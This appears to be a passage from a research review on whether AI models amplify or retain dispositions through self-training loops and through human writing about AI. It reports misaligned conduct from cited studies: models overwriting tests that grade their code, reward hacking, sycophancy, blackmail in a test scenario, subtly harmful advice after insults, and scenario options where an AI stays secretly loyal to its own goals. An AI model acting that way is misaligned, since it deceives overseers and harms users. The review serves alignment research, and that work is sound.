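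The gap was 10.32 percentage points in the pretrained model and 13.18 after a round of training on the human biographies. From there, the team compared further training on the same human text with training on two kinds of synthetic biography. In seeded generation, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In few-shot generation, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones. Each round started either from the model's latest weights or from an earlier checkpoint (described in one place as the base model and in another as the human-trained one). The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the model scored 42.1 after the first round of training on human biographies.

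| Further training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, continued | 12.57 | 11.31 | 12.44 | 12.57 | – | 34.6 |
| Seeded, continued | 15.84 | 15.37 | 15.90 | 20.37 | 19.38 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot, continued | 16.36 | 18.82 | 15.64 | 13.93 | 13.45 | 24.6 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.51 | 17.40 | 14.15 | 18.34 | 17.92 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.39 | 16.44 | 18.15 | 19.66 | 18.90 | 37.3 |

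When all the training text was human-written, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 and never returned to the pretrained model's 10.32. The team report no repeat runs or error bars, so a difference of one or two points may be noise and isn't enough to conclude that human text made the model more biased overall. The results better support the finding that five rounds of purely human text did not remove the gap. This is likely because the team balanced the corpus across professions but not between men and women within each profession, and about nine in ten of the nurses in the test biographies are women.

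The human-only run also lost general knowledge, so repeated training on a narrow set of biographies is enough to damage the model. But its gap between men and women did not widen, which suggests that the synthetic text caused the widening in other runs. The fall in the few-shot run probably reflects damage to the model rather than a recovery, since a model that only guesses has no gap. By round five, that model was at chance on MMLU, a test with four options per question, and its accuracy at picking the profession had dropped from 80% to 72%.

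Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting from the same model each round partly prevents the growth in bias. The evidence is mixed, since the restarted run ended with less bias than the run without restarts when using seeded text, but more when using few-shot text. With seeded text, the restarted run's bias grew mostly in the first round and then stayed roughly level, which makes sense if every round begins from the same model.

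Seeded generation also kept much human text in the training data. With 30-token human openings, the model wrote only about 52% of an average biography, yet the gap still reached 19 to 20 points. All of the human text was in the openings, so the model learned how to continue a biography only from its own writing.

The gap changed very differently from one profession to another. The pretrained model had almost no gap for attorneys. The first round of human text gave it a gap of 20.5 points in men's favour, and five rounds of seeded text widened this to 49. For nurses, the gap in women's favour grew from 3.9 to 8.8 and then to 42.8. The gap for pastors was already 30.3 points in men's favour in the pretrained model, rose to 43.8 with human text and was 42.3 at the end. It never fell below 35 points in any of the synthetic runs.

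### Seven planted traits

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, ran the broadest set of experiments. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They tested seven traits: sycophancy, misalignment (risky financial advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. In each run, they seeded a model with a trait by training it on a small set of examples, then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score rose at least 15 points above the seeded model's in any cycle from the fourth onwards. This criterion leans towards finding amplification because one high score was enough to meet it.

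In the supervised setting, the team restarted from the initial model in every cycle and trained it to imitate the previous model's answers to requests for advice. The traits mostly faded or held steady in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, and the exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the set-up. Superstitious optimism grew when the team planted it with 24 examples and generated 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 planted examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When the team reran a selection of set-ups with new random seeds, the trait grew in 43 of 170 runs if they reused the same model with the planted trait, but in only 1 of 170 if they retrained that model as well.

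As a trait grew stronger, the model's outputs usually deteriorated. The most superstitious model ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and models with amplified hopelessness repeated apologies. Sycophancy was a worrying exception, because models with that trait amplified stayed fluent while praising users for things like stopping their medication.

With more generated data, traits persisted better but did not grow. The bliss score stayed about level with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle, and in some runs it lasted for 20 cycles. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, found a similar pattern in a much simpler system, linear regression that repeatedly refits its own predictions. Each refit is an exact copy unless there are fewer samples than parameters, in which case it loses part of the signal, and weak signals disappear first. With twice as many parameters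 as samples, a signal along a direction with 25 times the ordinary variance keeps about 68% of its strength after ten fits, while one along an ordinary direction keeps 0.1%. This may be why language models lose a faintly planted trait and keep a strongly planted one, although they are not linear regressions.

Roe and colleagues also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate pretraining on web text. They tested bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Only 12 of 270 trials, or 4%, met the criterion for amplification. In Qwen3-32B, misalignment and bliss grew with 30 generated documents per cycle but not with 50.

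### Repeated preference training

DPO gave a different result when Roe and colleagues used it to simulate users who always prefer the newer model. In each cycle, the preferred responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, and training continued from the latest weights. In Qwen3-4B, bliss and superstitious optimism grew reliably across many settings and became extreme in some runs. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all. The judge's coherence ratings stayed fairly high, although sentences became much shorter.

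The reference model in these runs was the checkpoint that began each cycle, so it changed along with the model and the drift could accumulate. When the team restarted every cycle from the initial model and also used it as the reference, the growth mostly stopped. The one exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where scores stopped rising only after the second cycle.

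It is tempting to credit the fixed reference for this, but the mathematics of DPO suggests otherwise. If the preferred responses come from the previous model $\pi_{j-1}$ and the rejected ones from the initial model $\pi_0$, the loss is lowest at

$$\pi_j(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\pi_0$ is the reference and the ratio depends only on whether a response shows the trait, each cycle multiplies the difference between the trait's current and initial log-odds by $1/\beta$. Roe and colleagues used $\beta$ from 0.025 to 0.4, so this factor was at least 2.5. A trait that appears in 10% of the initial model's responses and 12% of the previous model's would rise to 15.6% at $\beta=0.4$ and to 46% at $\beta=0.1$. A fixed reference limits drift when the reward stays the same, but here the implied reward grows with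 every cycle.

So the restarted runs probably held steady because each cycle was short. In each cycle of the main runs, the model trained on at most 160 pairs, once each. This moved it only a small part of the way to the optimum, and the restart then discarded that movement. When the weights carried over between cycles, the small movements added up.

Carrying weights over from one cycle to the next was not enough to amplify a trait. Roe and colleagues also tried it with document training, where no trait grew significantly, and with supervised training on hopelessness, where the pattern was about the same as with restarts. Preference training differs because it rewards the model for moving further from an earlier version of itself. The trait also grew when the rejected responses came from the model two cycles back instead of the initial model.

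### What happened to the initial model's own level

In these results, "decay" refers to the planted trait. Before planting, the average sycophancy score was already about 23 for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Llama-3.3-70B, and the average hopelessness score was about 2 and 4.5, respectively. When planted traits faded, scores generally returned to the initial model's level, and the restarted DPO runs for superstitious optimism and misanthropy stayed close to that level throughout. These results don't suggest that the loop would have pushed the original sycophancy below 20.

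Roe and colleagues did not run the loop on a model without a planted trait, so they did not directly measure how an original disposition changes. Their definition of amplification subtracts the seeded model's score, so a model that began and ended at 23 would count as unchanged. The scores are averages of a judge's ratings, so a score of 23 does not mean that the model flattered 23% of users.

### Why the studies disagree

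Every restart from the initial model restores its original biases, because they are in its weights. A planted trait is not in those weights, so it can survive a restart only through the synthetic text, which copies it imperfectly. The fading traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments are therefore consistent with the persistent gaps in the restarted biography runs.

The content of the human text also matters. Biographies with an uneven gender balance preserved a gender gap, and centrist articles made GPT-2 more centrist. Human text can also reduce a bias that it does not share. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models preferred their own news summaries to those of other models. One round of fine-tuning reduced this preference whatever the source of the data, and human-written data reduced it the most. The training was not repeated, so it is unknown whether the effect would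 last through several rounds.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion even within a single run. In the seeded biography run that continued from its latest weights, the equal-opportunity gap rose by about half and the score on SoFA, another test of social bias, doubled. But on a third test, CrowS-Pairs, the rate at which the model preferred the stereotyped sentence fell from 57.8% to 55.6% over the synthetic rounds. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated a training loop in which users' feedback changes what data the developer collects. Across three tasks, the loop increased the model's preference bias but reduced the differences in its performance between groups.

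Model size may matter too. An existing bias grew most clearly in GPT-2 and a model with half a billion parameters, while the models that mostly stayed the same had up to 70 billion. But these studies cannot isolate the effect of size, because researchers tracked original biases in the smaller models, while the larger ones had planted traits.

### Level and change from baseline

Most of these papers emphasise how much a bias changed, which depends on the baseline. For three runs, the table compares the final level of bias with three possible baselines, in percentage points.

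| Run | Final level | Against the loop's first model | Against the pretrained model | Against the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles, 10% human text kept | 41.9 | −11.8 | −4.9 | +8.6 |
| Gender gap, human text only | 12.6 | −0.6 | +2.3 | Not measured |
| Toxicity, random sampling | 14.5 | 0 | Not reported | −8.5 |

The first run looks like a success compared with either model, but its output still leaned further right than the articles it learned from. In the second, the gap shrank or grew slightly depending on which model is used as the baseline, but measuring only the change misses the gap of more than 12 points that remained. The third shows no change, although about one completion in seven was toxic.

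Measuring only drift is most misleading when an anchor holds a disposition in place, because a harmful model can show zero drift just as a harmless one can. Over five rounds of seeded text, the gap in accuracy between male and female pastors narrowed by only 1.5 points, leaving the model 42 points more accurate on male pastors.

A change from baseline still shows what the self-training loop did. The absolute level shows whether the result is acceptable, and the level in the human text shows where retained human data would be expected to move the model. For gender gaps, the level in the human text is hard to obtain, because the measure describes a model's answers and has no direct equivalent in a corpus.

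### Missing experiments

No published experiment appears to have put a modern assistant through a self-training loop, tracked a disposition it already had, and varied either the share of human data or the strength of a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference. Taori and Hashimoto came closest for human data. They varied the amounts of human and synthetic text in their GPT-2 loop and report the same overall pattern, but they measured toxicity in a model that only completes sentences. In their tweet experiment, Kovač and colleagues varied the political lean of the human text.

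The obvious missing experiment in preference training is to carry the weights forward while keeping the initial model as the reference. Roe and colleagues changed the weights and the reference at the same time when they restarted. The formula for the optimum predicts that the trait would still grow over enough cycles, but a limited run could show something different. Roe and colleagues also suggest that future work test mixing supervised training on a fixed, curated dataset into the DPO loop. This would combine both kinds of anchor, and the curated data could include examples of the behaviour the developer wants instead of the inherited one.

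Entrenchment is also untested in these loops, because none of them selected against an unwanted disposition. The closest case is the beam-search run, where generation pushed toxicity down but the human text was more toxic than the model's output. Toxicity fell by only three points in 13 rounds. The human text may have kept it from falling further, but testing this would require running the same loop without human text, and Taori and Hashimoto did not report such a run.

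## Does human writing about AI shape how AI models behave?

In controlled experiments, adding or removing text about AI in a model's training data changes how often the model picks a harmful action when a prompt casts it as an AI assistant. Later training usually weakens the effect, and results are mixed on tasks that differ from the situations in the text.

### The hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment

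The web contains many portrayals of AI, including novels in which computers turn on their makers, news of chatbots behaving badly, and research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. In *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models* (2025), Alexander Turner of Google DeepMind argued that training on such text could make models behave as it describes. When a pretrained model continues a passage whose speaker is introduced as an AI assistant, the continuation depends on what the training text associates with AI. A model trained on many warnings about deceptive AI may therefore deceive because deception fits the AI character it learned from them. This is called self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend.

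The proposed mechanism is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model can act on statements from its training text even when the prompt doesn't repeat them. For example, a model trained on articles that describe a chatbot as always answering in German may answer in German when a prompt gives it that chatbot's name. A model's pretraining prior is the behaviour it predicts for a character, such as an AI assistant, before any assistant training.

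Both kinds of anchor can carry this prior into a self-training loop. Retained human text contains the portrayals of AI, and a reference model trained on such text already has whatever disposition they produced.

Some readers of Turner's post doubted that the portrayals matter much. One pointed out that a model can learn about self-preservation without any fictional AI. Another expected a sufficiently capable system to work out deception for itself. Turner replied that he was concerned with whether training on the statement that AIs deceive makes a model more likely to deceive, not with whether the model knows about deception. He also wrote that developers should change how they train models, and that people who worry about AI should keep saying so. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he called the effect "pretty hypothetical". Anthropic has since blamed text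 that portrays AI as evil for Claude Opus 4's blackmail in a test scenario, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026).

### Pretraining on different portrayals

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis by changing the pretraining data. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from ordinary web text. The other 50 billion were for a final stage called midtraining, which used longer, higher-quality documents and some multiple-choice questions.

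There were four main conditions. The first used ordinary data. In the second, a filter removed documents that discussed AI or that portrayed other intelligent non-human characters negatively, which came to 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The third and fourth used unfiltered data plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes decision. The AI chose badly in one set and well in the other. Language models wrote these documents in formats such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and plot summaries.

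The team measured the results with 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from well-known texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The misaligned action is always appealing in that it would help an AI with almost any goal. The added documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each direction. The other 1,503 questions were based on textbooks and had no matching documents.

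The table shows the percentage of the time each model chose the misaligned action. It includes two more models that received the added documents only during midtraining. The last two columns give the results after post-training, with a prompt describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training data | Before, matched | Before, held-out | After, matched | After, held-out |
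|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI discourse filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AI added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AI added in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |

Filtering gives the most direct evidence about human writing, because the added documents are all synthetic. Removing AI discourse lowered misaligned choices by 14 percentage points on the matched questions and 18 on the held-out ones. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing about AI as well as the warnings, so the result doesn't show that negative portrayals caused the whole difference. The model trained on the filtered data still chose the misaligned action in 22% of held-out cases, so writing about AI cannot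 be the only source of such choices.

Documents about misaligned AI, when spread through all of pretraining, added only six points on the matched questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the held-out questions. This contradicts the simplest version of the hypothesis, that a model picks up whatever behaviour its training text attributes to AI.

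The model given misaligned documents only in midtraining was trained on about a tenth as many of them, yet its misaligned choices rose by 20 points or more on both sets of questions. Timing therefore matters as well as amount. Tice and colleagues also found that the model given misaligned documents throughout became substantially less misaligned early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on more of them, and they have no clear explanation for this.

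The form of the text may matter too. The team also used public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn, but these worked much less well than the documents about specific high-stakes decisions. The team suggest that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that a small model may not connect a friendly companion with a decision about shutdown. This may be a reason to doubt that science fiction influences models more than direct discussion of AI risk does, although the team tested only favourable stories.

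### What remains after post-training

In post-training, all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning on about 2.15 million conversations, followed by DPO on roughly 260,000 preference pairs. The advantage of the aligned documents remained large afterward. On the matched questions, the model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with aligned documents throughout. The benefit of filtering shrank by more than half, to six percentage points on matched questions and eight on held-out ones.

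The disposition may have persisted because post-training put little pressure on it. The safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, whereas the test questions were about deception, power-seeking and similar behaviour. The DPO stage also anchored the model to a reference model, but the team did not run a version without this anchor, so it is unclear how much it contributed.

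The hardest result to explain is that the model trained throughout on misaligned documents did better after post-training than the models trained on ordinary or filtered data. If post-training had reached the penalised optimum with the same reward gap in every model, the log-odds of a misaligned choice would have shifted equally in all of them, but the shifts differed. When the prompt said only that the model was an AI assistant, the log-odds on the matched questions fell by 0.15 with ordinary data, by 1.04 with misaligned documents added throughout, and by 0.85 with misaligned documents added in midtraining. They rose by 0.33 with aligned documents added throughout.

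Documents about misaligned AI may therefore have made post-training more effective. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. In that case, the midtrained version ended up worse than the ordinary model mainly because it started out so much worse. But its disadvantage on the held-out questions ranged from 2.5 to 8.7 points depending on the prompt. The team trained only one model per condition, so differences at the lower end could easily be due to chance.

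Changing the prompt also tests more directly whether the AI role matters. When the post-trained model with ordinary data was told that it was an AI assistant, instead of being given only the instructions for answering, its rate of misaligned choices on the held-out questions rose from 29% to 39%, while the filtered model's rate barely changed, from 25% to 26%. The hypothesis predicts this difference, because the filtered model had learned much less about how AIs supposedly behave. But the same prompt lowered the rate from 43% to 26% in Llama 2 7B, a public model from Meta, and from 12% to 8% in OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI. A developer's post-training can evidently give the label "AI assistant" better associations than the corpus did.

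OLMo 2 also shows that a model can score well without special documents about AI. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, it chose the misaligned action in 8% of matched cases and 4% of held-out ones, slightly better than the best model trained on unfiltered data plus aligned documents. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether late intervention is enough. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of pretraining documents. Each reflection followed the marker that later introduced the assistant's replies, and commented on the surrounding text in light of a written set of values. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens made better choices in unfamiliar dilemmas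 about AI when the reflections appeared from the start of pretraining, but not when they were added only in midtraining. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller experiment to 19 points in this one.

The two studies may disagree because they tested different kinds of generalisation. Tice and colleagues used documents describing AIs in situations much like the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues used reflections on ordinary web text. Late training may be enough for familiar situations, but a disposition may need earlier training to extend beyond them. If so, a small set of late documents might not undo the effects of portrayals of AI spread through the original corpus.

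### What a forced choice can show

A two-option question gives a model both actions and measures which one it rates as more likely or more fitting. To misbehave in a real task, an agent has to notice that deception or sabotage is possible, plan it and carry it out over several steps. Tice and colleagues say that their models were not capable enough to be tested on such tasks, and that their scores reflect tendencies rather than the ability to act on them. A lower score could mean that the model is less inclined to misbehave, or only that it has learned which answer a good AI is supposed to give.

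The format can also distort the rates. The team presented each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The model with ordinary data had the strongest preference for one position, which would push its score towards 50%. If position alone decided a fifth of its answers, it would choose the first option 60% of the time. With that same bias, a model with the filtered model's preferences would score 35% on the matched questions instead of 31%. Position could account for about four of the 14 points between the two models, but not for rates as high as 67% or as low as 6%.

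The held-out questions also resembled the training material. They had no matching documents, but they covered similar risks in the same format, and the same model wrote both. Good results on them show that the effect extends to new scenarios of a similar kind, but not how an agent would behave.

### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (early 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic measured what models did rather than which option they selected. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers continued training pretrained models on synthetic documents about Claude, Anthropic's assistant. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it never did this. Neither set contained demonstrations. They then gave the models file-processing tasks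 with an incentive to cheat. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive phone review could exaggerate the phone's features.

In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude did it, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said the opposite. In Haiku, a separate model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set of documents and fell to 2.9% with the second. Results were less consistent in other models, where one showed no rise and another showed no fall. Some of the smallest model's answers were incoherent to begin with, which may explain its result.

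The documents also affected behaviour beyond the tasks they described. After minimal further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on pro-hacking documents agreed more often with users' political views. It also tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version without added documents. More realistic post-training reduced these attempts to about zero and greatly weakened the other effects, though small differences in reward hacking and sycophancy remained.

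In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reasoning about how to maximise reward. When training continued in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking, all the models hacked more, but those that had earlier been trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. This suggests that an expectation about AI can survive post-training in a form that ordinary tests miss, and that later training with a flawed reward can bring it out.

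AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that these results are weak evidence about the models people use, because fine-tuning makes a set of documents far more prominent than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, and because even simple post-training removed most of the effect. The pretraining experiments partly support the first point, since misaligned documents had a much greater effect when they came late in training. But filtering ordinary web text also changed the results, so such text can matter even when it isn't concentrated at the end of training. The second point is stronger, because post-training greatly reduced the influence of unfavourable documents in both studies, and neither used post-training as extensive as a large developer's.

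### A test with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a larger test from March 2026, using documents that Tice and colleagues had released. The team started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. They left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effects.

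On the two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents did best and the one trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and all three models chose the aligned action much more often. The differences were even smaller on the held-out questions.

The pattern disappeared in most of the more realistic tests. Seven evaluations of chat responses covered topics such as deception in conversations taken from ChatGPT traffic, compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, and blackmail. The model with aligned documents and the model with misaligned documents scored about the same on five. The first did better on blackmail, and the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the model without added documents. In agentic tests, which included secret rule-breaking and cheating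 on impossible coding problems, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

These results are evidence against simple imitation. If the model had copied the AIs in the documents, the misaligned set should have made it behave worse than it did with no documents. OpenAI suggests instead that both sets made alignment a more prominent topic, which may have helped later training improve the model's behaviour. This resembles the earlier finding that a model trained on misaligned documents throughout pretraining did unusually well after post-training.

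The experiment does not show how much existing human writing about AI affects the models' behavior. All three models began from the same ordinary pretraining, so they shared whatever they had learned from that writing. Measuring its effect would require pretraining a model without it and then testing that model on agentic tasks. The added documents were also quite narrow, and the team notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

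The scenarios in OpenAI's test did not reliably influence agents, but other text about AI can influence them in some settings. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discussed the written specification of how the model should behave. They report that this substantially reduced agentic misalignment. They also found that two models given identical alignment training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on the specification in the documents.

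### When later training leaves the motive open

The effect of a portrayal also depends on whether later training contradicts it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who followed an egalitarian charter, and another described clerks who chose the cheapest crew. The team trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on one set or the other. They then fine-tuned the models on assignments where both motives led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without showing the clerk's motive.

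When the team later made the two motives conflict, the largest model followed whichever motive its training documents had described. It obeyed the charter in 90% of cases after training on charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew in 92% after training on the other documents. The starting preference stayed in place, as it does under a KL penalty when rewards are equal.

The outcome changed when the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with cases that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. The model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. This is a good reason not to judge a model's behaviour in a task by what it says about itself.

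The documents also had only a limited effect on rules that fine-tuning did not demonstrate. Adherence to two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. The effect also depended on the method of later training. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these results come from a single training run.

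The fictional setting helped separate the documents' influence from what the models already knew. Real portrayals of AI are more varied and come from many sources throughout pretraining, so they may be harder to override than a charter introduced only near the end. But the experiment suggests that inherited expectations should matter most when later examples and rewards don't specify the motive behind a response.

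### Human text about people

Models may also form expectations about the people who use them. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on sets of documents that described the same uses of AI but attributed different motives to users. For example, one set described researchers using literature reviews to share findings with the public, while an exploitative set described them using the reviews to hide contrary evidence and mislead funders. Models trained on the exploitative set inferred negative intent in 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. Training on documents about misaligned AI produced a different pattern of beliefs and behaviour, so the distrust of users was not a general reaction to negative text about AI.

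Such descriptions could build up over generations of models. Developers publish reports on how people use and misuse AI, which can enter the next model's training data. In the experiment, beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up 1% of the training tokens. A self-training loop that keeps human-written text would keep the accounts of users in that text along with the accounts of AI.

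Human writing also contains a great deal of deception and flattery that has nothing to do with AI, such as con artists' tricks, office politics and insincere praise, and a filter for AI discourse does not remove it. To measure one way such material can affect an assistant, *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 synthetic stories in which one person asked another for everyday advice. In 100 of the stories, the adviser responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. None of the characters was an AI.

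The resulting model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it, including some about medicine and home safety, which the stories did not cover. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9%. Neither model gave harmful advice when the user stayed polite. In related experiments, the assistant picked up habits more often from helpful, courteous characters than from dismissive ones. Bad conduct by a character who otherwise resembles an assistant may therefore have more influence than the same conduct by an obvious villain. Removing every mention of AI from the retained text would not remove this kind of bad conduct.

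## What removes a disposition that anchoring preserves?

Removing the anchor is rarely enough to eliminate a disposition, because training that neither rewards nor discourages a disposition tends to leave it in place. The best results so far come from training the model, before reinforcement learning begins, on new text that explains why one response is better than another.

### Training without a penalty

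A model can stay close to its starting point even without a penalty for moving away from it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and compared it with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. At similar performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models' scores on unrelated tests barely changed, while the fine-tuned models' scores fell much more. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, and it was much smaller under reinforcement learning.

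The cause seems to be that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses. In a further comparison, a variant that only imitated the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from fixed sets of good and bad answers behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

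Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this result. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, training converges to the policy closest to the starting model $\pi_0$ among those that always succeed. If the model can represent any distribution, that policy is

$$\pi^\dagger(y\mid x)=\pi_0(y\mid x,\ \text{success})$$

A disposition therefore ends up at the rate it had among the starting model's successful responses, just as in the curated loops without human data. Suppose a model solves 40% of its problems and flatters the user in 30% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 18% overall. Perfect training with no anchor raises flattery to 30%, the rate already present in the starting model's correct answers. Real updates can depart from this ideal. Rad and colleagues showed that GRPO favours whichever correct response is already most common, so dropping the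 penalty may change the disposition, but in a direction the developer did not choose.

Ordinary fine-tuning also implicitly limits how far a model moves, for example through small learning rates and early stopping. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on school mathematics mostly stayed within 0.3 nats per token of where they began. That adds up to as much as 30 nats over a 100-token answer, while removing a disposition that appears in 90% of responses takes only 2.3 nats. Such a limit is loose enough to allow a correction, but the correction happens only if the training data favor it.

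### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour. They call this tendency elasticity. It consists of resistance, which makes a pretrained model hard to change, and rebound, which makes a model return faster the more training has changed it.

Ji and colleagues' theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. If a developer adds a little new data to a model that fits a large pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset together, its fit to each old dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining set is a thousand times larger, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to springs in series, where the weakest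 spring stretches most. The theorem assumes a particular statistical form for the data and a model that fits all of it jointly, whereas developers usually train in stages.

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama models and saved three checkpoints of each. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' responses, and vice versa. Training later checkpoints on earlier ones' responses gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the closest pair of losses was 0.1719 and 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so a lower loss is only indirect evidence of resistance.

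In the rebound experiments, models trained first on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that saw more examples in the first stage started the second stage performing better, but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. These results show that a small amount of opposing data can undo alignment, but not that a model reverts on its own.

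Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the same effect. They derive how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes the share of good responses, and split the change into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current behaviour. Let $p$ be the model's probability of producing a good response. In the simplest case, the rebound force is

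$$-\,p\,C_{+}+(1-p)\,C_{-}$$

where $C_+$ and $C_-$ measure how concentrated the good and bad responses are on a few possibilities. The force pushes down when good responses are common and narrow, and up when bad ones are. It has no term for the pretraining data. When the new data are the model's own unselected responses, the two forces cancel on average, so this theory predicts no systematic return to pretraining behaviour in an uncurated self-training loop.

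The experiments used base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Safe models returned quickly to their initial level when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models lost most of their bad behaviour within a few steps of training on harmless data. Rebound therefore works in both directions, which helps when the goal is to remove a disposition that recent training introduced.

Models that had learned safety from a fixed template also lost it faster than models that had learned it from varied answers, even when the later training data were general instructions unrelated to safety. However, the models had already trained on those same instructions before the safety stage, so they may have been reverting to that earlier training rather than to pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that some examples cause more reversion than others,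 and that the examples the aligned model predicts badly cause the most.

Huang, Chen and Dong trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the measured rate was back near its initial level, and then trained towards the behaviour again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back, for misalignment as well as for safety. This is their most worrying result because a corrected model can match a clean one on tests of the behaviour and still relapse more easily.

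### A disposition that safety training missed

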